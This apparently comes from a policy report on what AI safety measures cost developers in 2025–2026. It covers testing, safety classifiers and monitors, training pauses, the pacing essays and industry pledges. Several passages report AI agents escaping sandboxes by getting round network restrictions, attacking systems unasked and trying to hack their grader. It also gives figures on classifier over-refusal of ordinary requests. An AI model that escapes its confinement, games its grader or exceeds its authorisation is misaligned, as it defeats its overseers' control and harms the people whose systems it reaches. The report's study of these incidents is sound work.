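Researchers have found ways to save money on testing, but these suit some purposes better than others. The Hugging Face article reports that testers can cut question-and-answer tests to a hundredth of their size or less and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents that act over many steps, the saving is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping a run once its outcome looks predictable. That makes sense for a company comparing two versions of its product, but a safety tester risks stopping just before a late success like those AISI found.

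Waiting for a test to finish may cost a developer far more than the test itself. Gan's illustrative figure for the cost of a month's delay alone is 2.75% of a lab's expected value. At that rate, a two-week delay would cost a company worth $100 billion about $1.4 billion. A test that runs alongside other work causes no delay, but the comparison suggests why a developer that can easily afford the tokens may still want its testers to hurry.

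### How developers cut back on testing

Anthropic's first safety policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months of improvements to a trained model, or a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough tests and better testing methods.

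The same revision removed a rule that testers use 1% of compute for elicitation and a requirement to leave a sixfold safety buffer below each danger threshold. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how much later improvements would add to a model's capabilities. Anthropic's reasons were that specific methods go out of date and that the science of testing was too immature to set a precise buffer.

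The first reason is plausible, since a rushed quarterly test can miss abilities that a longer one would reveal. But the change also gives models more time to gain unexpected abilities between tests. *TasteVal* found that the models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, it would double between quarterly tests and quadruple between half-yearly ones. Outsiders can also check a figure such as 1% more easily than a promise to match attackers' efforts.

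The tests took up the attention of Anthropic's own experts, and would have done so even if every other developer had also been testing quarterly. Nothing in Anthropic's explanation concerned its rivals.

Competition appears to have played a larger part at OpenAI. Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups had only days to test the company's latest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. Her sources blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, because automated tests save time on routine questions but do not replace months of human testing for unforeseen dangers.

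Safety reports have also come late or been omitted. Google made an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, available in late March 2025. It published the model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until August. A late report does not prove that a company skipped the tests, but customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could read the results.

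### What safeguards cost to run

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that check requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons, using written rules about what to allow. In Anthropic's tests, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the classifiers cut the success rate of automated attempts to trick the model they protect from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. That would mean 3,800 more refusals per million conversations, most of them probably of harmless requests.

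Leike had thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Anthropic nevertheless put classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, then looked for ways to reduce the compute they needed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small first check screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second check that uses more compute. For example, if the first check adds 0.5% to the compute used and the second adds 25%, but only 2% of exchanges reach the second, the total added is 1%. The actual system used one-fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that read every exchange, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

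Anthropic now promises to keep safeguards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The promise sets a level of protection rather than spending, so the company can keep it while cutting the cost. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from the classifiers, and OpenAI refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Both arrangements reduce the number of ordinary customers who have legitimate requests refused.

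Refusals can still drive away legitimate users. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight research tasks in *TasteVal*, so *TasteVal* tested them on the other seven. A paying customer with that task would have had to use another company's model. This is a relative cost, so it would disappear if every developer refused the same requests.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". A developer could save money by having a small model watch a large one, but METR found in experiments that a monitor's accuracy depends on how strong it is relative to the model it watches. Developers may therefore have to pay for better monitors as their models improve.

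Safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning, although the loss varies greatly with the method. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 31 percentage points when the training examples were short, direct refusals. Accuracy fell by only about 7 points when the examples included reasoning, but the model was then more likely to give harmful answers. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, used 1,000 carefully selected examples, which improved safety scores by 40% on average and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1%. The two papers used different models and tests, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer with a poor method could lose many times as much reasoning performance as a rival with a good one, even if the same rule applied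 to both.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

Alignment research competes with new products for the same chips. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

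The team never received that much, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work cited in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024). They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came near using the promised amount. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

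Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the burden would have been smaller than the 20% figure suggested. The promise covered 20% of the compute the company had in 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023, the team would get 20 in total, or 5 a year if the company spread them evenly over four years. If the company's supply then tripled, all 20 units together would be less than 7% of it.

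Cost may not have been the only reason for the shortage. Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and the team may have lost influence as a result. The promise was also easy to break quietly, because nobody outside OpenAI could see how it divided its chips. No rival had made a similar promise, so keeping it would have left OpenAI with less computing power for other work and put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. Even if a rule had required every developer to make the same commitment, each would have had a reason to count other work as alignment research.

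### Fixed and proportional costs

A $5 million testing programme is 1% of the cost of a $500 million training run and 10% of the cost of a $50 million one, so a fixed cost takes a larger share of the smaller developer's budget. The 1% rule that Anthropic dropped would require $5 million from the larger developer but only $500,000 from the smaller. Its replacement, matching the effort of likely attackers, is closer to a fixed cost, because a smaller developer does not face attackers with fewer resources.

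At today's prices, running standard tests is a small expense for any frontier developer. Repeating a whole leaderboard of nine models eight times costs $320,000, or 0.64% of $50 million. A developer would probably reach $5 million only by adding laboratory trials, purpose-built ranges and a permanent staff. The fixed costs become a burden much sooner for universities and independent auditors. The Hugging Face article warns that if only the leading labs can afford reliable tests, outside checks on their results will be partial and sometimes absent, unless someone subsidises them.

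The article also points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay for the same tests separately, and it recommends sharing detailed records. If five developers split the $5 million equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of the larger budget and 2% of the smaller. Both developers could afford that, but the smaller one would still spend ten times as large a share of its budget. If the records are shared widely, models may learn the answers in training, so *TasteVal* withholds its tasks.

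Testing can also take a fixed amount of time, however often a company releases models. Two weeks of testing take up a quarter of the schedule for a company that releases a model every eight weeks, but a thirteenth for one that releases every six months.

The same percentage overhead from classifiers and monitoring can hurt one developer more than another, even though these costs are roughly proportional to use and so seem fairer to small developers. Suppose one company spends 60 of every 100 in revenue on running its models and another spends 85, with no other costs. An overhead of 23.7% adds about 14 to the first company's costs and 20 to the second's. The first company's profit falls from 40 to 26, while the second goes from a profit of 15 to a loss of 5. At an overhead of 1%, each would lose less than 1, so making a safeguard cheaper can settle a dispute over who should pay for it.

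### Whether cheaper measures spread faster

Some evidence suggests that costs affect which safety measures developers adopt. OpenAI never kept its most expensive promise on alignment research, and Anthropic stopped promising security that it expected to require a long pause. Both companies use filters against weapons requests, which cost much less. Developers can run automated tests on every model, but laboratory trials with volunteers are too slow for that.

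Price alone does not explain which safety measures developers adopt. A model card costs almost nothing compared with training a model, yet Google and xAI published theirs late, while OpenAI took on monitoring that it described as expensive. Publishing a report can expose a company to criticism or delay a launch, whereas monitoring helps it find faults in its own product, and these differences may matter more than the cost of computing.

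The order of events also gives reason to doubt that low cost led companies to adopt these filters. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, described a two-stage filter for biological questions, in which a fast classifier passed suspicious material to a more capable model. Anthropic published its much cheaper design five months later, and it too had begun using classifiers while they were still costly. Both companies acted when they could no longer rule out that their models might help someone make a biological weapon, so a shared danger may have led them to adopt the filters at about the same time. A company that runs a safeguard on millions of conversations also has a strong reason to make it cheaper, so low cost may be as much a result of adoption as a cause of it.

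## Costs in time: pauses, waiting periods and calls to slow down together

A developer can buy more chips to replace the computing power that a safety filter uses, but it cannot recover a lost month. How much a delay hurts depends on how close the nearest rival is. Suppose lab A expects to finish its next model three months before lab B. If A waits six weeks, it loses about half its lead. If A were only a month ahead, the same wait would put it almost two weeks behind. If both labs wait six weeks, A keeps its lead, but each lab loses six weeks of sales of its new model.

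Some developers pause to repair their own model after it has done something wrong. Others slow down when nothing has gone wrong, to give safety research and governments time to catch up with the whole industry. A developer gets much of the benefit of repairing its own model, so it may stop to do so even while its rivals continue. Everyone shares the benefit of a general slowdown, so how developers divide the lost time should matter more there. In 2026 AI companies made several repairs and took a few small steps towards a general slowdown.

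### A letter and two pauses

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The letter had 1,134 signatures at first, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171.

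They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. They did not ask any company to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing pacing tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

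OpenAI's first pause came three weeks later, because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer trains and tests AI. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), the pause was to last two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

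The second pause followed another escape, on September 20. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again"), described how an agent working on an information search got round its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company considered this incident less serious than earlier ones, but it still stopped training and evaluating its newest models until October 1 and abandoned the training run in which the escape happened. ChatGPT and its service for business customers kept running, so OpenAI lost research time but no current sales.

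OpenAI also delayed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

OpenAI made none of these decisions conditional on what its rivals did. It accepted a disadvantage against them to fix its own models, which suggests that competition does not always prevent a developer from slowing down. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop, because a model that exceeds its limits is a poor product and a source of lawsuits. Its pauses are therefore weak evidence that it would accept a similar delay when its models were behaving well. According to the same Chinese report, Anthropic moved about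 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training after Claude models broke out of test environments run by outside partners.

### Amodei's first essay and the replies

On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. The next morning Amodei published the first of two essays on slowing down together.

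Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for concern. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet.

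Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" if they paced themselves together. He proposed three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would then coordinate on standards and speed, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, but Amodei said that the second required the whole industry and that parts of it were legally difficult without government support.

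The replies came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 that afternoon, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

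Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Altman, in contrast, said that AI progress should be slower than it could be. He said that safety arguments and monitoring "have significant costs", but that the slower pace would be well worth them.

### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety by law

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlined a federal law and listed steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. Under the proposed law, a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, which Amodei called an experiment and said might be extended.

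The rule would restrict research, but a developer could still sell the model during the wait. Suppose a lab finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers could use the newest model for 76 of every 90 days. With a 90-day wait, they could start using each model only on the day the lab finished its successor, so they would always work one generation behind.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group whose example supplied some of Gan's inputs, estimated how much such waits would slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty around them:

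| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for the legal wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, Lifland would prefer a longer wait. By these figures, Anthropic's voluntary wait would achieve about a fifth to a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to achieve.

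Anthropic's other main step, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, looks larger than the 14-day wait but may slow AI much less. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland used a model to estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so a later run can use better methods. The delay also happens only once, whereas the 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model.

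A delay in pretraining is also hard for outsiders to interpret. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Both could be partly right, since a real delay is less of a setback if it falls at a convenient time.

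Anthropic has paused general releases until it has better filters against misuse, and the pause has already delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It is also moving employees to safety work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. These steps give up sales and skilled labour as well as time, so the company may lose more from them than from the waiting period.

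The proposed legal wait could delay rival labs by very different amounts, depending on how regulators decide which models are significantly more capable. Suppose lab A finishes a model today, lab B finishes an equally good one in 60 days, and the wait is 90 days. If regulators compare each model with its own developer's previous one, A can use its model for research on day 90 and B on day 150, so A keeps its lead. If they compare each model with the best one anywhere, B's model is no advance, so B can use it on day 60, a month before A. A leader and a follower could therefore both support a waiting period in principle but fight over how to define "significantly more capable".

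### Whether any rival matched the delay

No rival is known to have matched Anthropic's delay in the first days after the second essay, although a decision of this size could take longer than that. The following table compares the other leaders' words in September with their companies' known delays up to early December:

| Leader | Position in September | Known delays |
|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Agreed with pacing | Two training pauses after incidents; GPT-6.1 Astra held back |
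| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Called the direction correct | None |
| Musk (SpaceXAI) | Agreed with Amodei | None |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Opposed a coordinated slowdown | None |

OpenAI came closest to matching Anthropic's delay. Its two training pauses total about 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic, but they stopped different kinds of work and came before Anthropic's delay, so they cannot have been a response to it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted that OpenAI had stopped after a model evaded its safeguards, while Amodei described Anthropic's delay as proactive and said no incident had prompted it. However, the delay also gives Anthropic time to protect its own model weights from theft.

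OpenAI answered the second essay on the same day with a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the two wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that "every frontier lab should be willing to make" the same commitment. A limit on future systems far beyond human ability would not necessarily delay anything OpenAI is building now.

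Constantin reports that the day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on AI that improves AI, Google DeepMind had credited that process for a leap in its Gemini models. This is compatible with Hassabis's support for a shared slowdown, but it suggests that his support had not yet made the company give up an advantage.

### What public support reveals

If a leader refuses to slow down alone but supports a rule for everyone, the obvious explanation is that the obstacle was losing ground to rivals. Anthropic's case fits this explanation well, since Amodei proposed a wait for the whole industry four to six times as long as the one he imposed on his own company. In Gan's model, too, a lab accepts much more delay under a common rule than it does alone.

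But when the four leaders agreed in September, no binding limit on speed existed, and nobody had asked them to accept a date or a penalty. They also had political reasons to sound cautious. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to pause advanced AI and make the most powerful systems illegal. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A leader who expected a ban might support a mild slowdown only because it was better than a ban, then oppose it once the threat had passed.

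An endorsement proves little in such a climate, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain leader would accept a binding slowdown. If 90% of willing leaders and 60% of unwilling ones would endorse Amodei's essay, an endorsement raises that chance only to 60%. If 50% of willing leaders and 10% of unwilling ones would voluntarily delay a model, a delay raises it to 83%. A delay is stronger evidence because fewer insincere leaders would accept the lost time.

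The investor David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a test of this kind on September 12. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise their calls to slow down would look like a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. The test is unfair to a company in a prisoner's dilemma, because such a company would sincerely welcome a common rule and still refuse the dare.

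Partial steps are a fairer test, because a company can take some of them even when it cannot adopt the whole measure. Anthropic has partly passed this test, although its steps may cost it less than they appear to. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay. Investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. But the price had been volatile, falling below the $83 offer price the week before, so one morning's trading is weak evidence of the delay's cost.

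Altman's clearest financial concession was to rule out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026. He told Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do and was better off doing it as a private company. Postponing a share sale forgoes or delays money, but it also lets a company avoid disclosing its finances. It is therefore weaker evidence of his willingness to slow down than delaying a working model would be.

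Zuckerberg's refusal shows that the head of a major AI company could openly oppose a joint slowdown, which makes the other leaders' support somewhat more informative. It also shows that sharing the delay among rivals does not win everyone's support.

Amodei named a figure that legislators can hold him to, 60 to 90 days, while Hassabis and Musk gave no such figure in their replies. This is much shorter than the extra year or two that he had said could greatly reduce the risk. His proposals are therefore good evidence that Anthropic would accept a shared delay of a few months, but they do not show whether it would accept one of several years.

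### Whether good practice pulls rivals upward

Amodei hopes that his "Race to the Top" will change rivals' behaviour before any law does. He counts on pressure from recruits, customers and the press, and on published safety techniques, which rivals can use without paying to develop them.

Amodei admits that although a company in the lead does more to raise its rivals' safety standards, its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety. If Anthropic's standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, this is a bad trade, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place.

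Mowshowitz also questions what recruits' explanations prove, because people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise a practice the company is proud of. When they repeat that praise to the employers they turned down, those employers may overestimate how much the practice matters. He still thinks the effect is usually good.

OpenAI's response to the idea of outside evaluators is the best recent evidence for Amodei's theory. Within four days of the first essay, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman had called the idea great and said OpenAI would follow. This is more direct evidence than the later White House accord, because Altman was responding to Anthropic's own proposal. But a company can admit evaluators without delaying a release, and so far there is no similar case of a company copying a rival's delay.

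A lab that waits would need very valuable recruits to make up for the lost time. In an 18-month race, a lab that waits six weeks would have to do research about 8% faster for the remaining time to finish on the original date. A good reputation could conceivably attract people who speed up research that much, but many of Anthropic's capabilities staff are moving to safety work, which slows capabilities research further. Waiting may also lose a lab customers, because many of them want the strongest model available.

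Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when it is a short-term disadvantage, but says it does not always do so. If Anthropic keeps its lead after January, rivals may learn that they can delay briefly without falling behind. If it loses its lead, its example may discourage them from delaying.

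### Why agreeing on speed is legally risky

Companies that want to slow down together also have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

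A joint pause is a hard case because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output. If four bakeries agree to bake less bread, their customers pay more or go without. If four AI companies agree to hold back better models, their customers also get less, even if the companies are trying to prevent a catastrophe.

A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement. Felstead contrasts this with a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could assist the project only with that project's consent, so the promise might lead to an illegal agreement. The same reasoning suggests that a lab that offers to wait 60 days if its rivals do, and gets a public "yes" from each of them, comes closer to an agreement than a lab that simply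 waits. The condition protects the lab from having to wait alone, but it may also expose the lab to a lawsuit.

Such a lawsuit came on September 18, six days after the first essay, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the companies hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

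Praising the same essay on the same day may not amount to an agreement, but the suit has made public support for a slowdown riskier than it was on September 12. It also makes it harder to tell whether rivals match each other's delays, because a company's lawyers might advise it not to announce that it is doing so.

A waiver would remove more legal risk than guidance would, but companies could abuse it by using safety talks as cover to agree on release dates that suited them commercially. Customers would have lost a way to challenge such agreements. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026).

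The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on which kinds of cooperation they consider acceptable, while remaining free to act against abuses. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Felstead suggests restoring these with explicit protection for AI safety research. Companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

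Clear guidance from regulators would probably help more with joint testing than with a joint pause. OpenAI and Anthropic tested models together in 2025 but used only models they had already released, and Felstead thinks they may have done so because they feared regulators. Clear guidance could reduce that fear. But it would not bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers, who could normally collect three times their losses if they won an antitrust case. If a pause cost subscribers $10 million, the companies might have to pay $30 million.

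The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, already limits damages to actual losses for some collaborations, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress extend it to restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk and are temporary, transparent and open to review.

A waiting period set by Congress would avoid much of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with its rivals. US courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Leaders therefore have a good legal reason to ask for legislation first, whether they sincerely want a shared slowdown or expect that the legislation will never pass.

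## Joint pledges by AI companies and the laws that followed

Since 2023, AI companies have jointly made three large sets of safety promises, each with a government's encouragement. None limits how fast a company may develop AI or how many models it may release, so signing them carried less antitrust risk than a joint pause would. In principle, a joint pledge also removes much of the relative cost of safety, because every signatory takes on the same duties. But these pledges include no penalties, so a company that quietly breaks one saves money that its rivals still spend on safety.

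### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous behaviour, with help from outsiders
- share safety information with other companies and with governments
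- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- support research on the risks to society
- use AI to help with society's greatest problems.

Publishing a report takes a developer few resources. Protecting model weights can take far more, as when Anthropic delayed training by more than a month to improve its security. The July version of the pledge also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company behind the leaders could sign it and have to do almost nothing. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

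In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the record of all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits which employees can reach its model weights. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

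The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This is the opposite of what we might expect from race models, because the six include the companies that compete hardest at the frontier and so have the most reason to skimp on safety. They may have had less to change, as Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' existing practices already fitted the promises better. Some of the other companies hardly develop models, so a promise to guard model weights had little to do with their business.

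Marking AI-generated audio and images scored highest of the eight commitments, at 92%. This figure is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper gives 22.9% in one passage, but only 17% matches the individual companies' scores.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

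A company that scored zero may have protected its weights without saying so, since companies had not promised to publish their security practices and a full description could help a thief. But for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more without weakening their security.

Under the commitments, nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had done anything because of the commitments.

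### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next joint pledge came in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and Britain co-hosted. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the pledge drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. These companies had therefore paid part of the cost before they signed, while others had to start from nothing.

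Twenty companies eventually signed, including the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, define thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

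Writing such a framework takes a few employees some months, while stopping development could make a company fall behind its rivals. But each company set its own thresholds, and could choose ones that were very unlikely ever to require a stop.

The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which appeared that November, reported that eight of the 20 had not, including all three Chinese companies. The leading American developers had all published one. The companies that hadn't were therefore mostly some way behind the frontier, and they gained little advantage over the leaders by not publishing.

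The published frameworks vary in what they commit a company to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 on 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more critical of the frameworks' vague wording, because it makes it hard to predict what a company would do or to judge afterwards whether it kept its promise.

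The Seoul promise to stop has also weakened. It makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote such exceptions into their own frameworks in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause even if its rivals did not in 2026. None of the three has clearly broken the Seoul promise, because each can still say that its models remain below its own thresholds.

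Companies that don't meet their pledges risk public criticism but no formal penalty. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledges by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before the model's safety report. Google had published the report by then, and the accusation did not force it to change the model.

### The White House accord of 2026

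On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor. An independent board committee should make sure that the company fixes any problems found.

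These steps are cheap for companies of this size. If a company hired 50 people at $1 million each and paid an auditor $10 million a year, the total of $60 million would be about 0.09% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The added cost is probably lower, since the companies already took some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

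Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown earlier that month. Yet he came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He may have been willing to share the cost of auditors but not to lose time. The accord leaves each company free to set its own pace, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

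Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other leaders agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Cost is probably not the reason, since both companies could easily afford an auditor and had joined the two earlier pledges. The accord therefore does not cover even all the large American developers.

At first, the accord had no timetable. On December 3 the six companies agreed to form an internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. Each company made a weaker promise that it "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As of December 6, none of the deadlines had passed,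 so it was too early to say who would comply.

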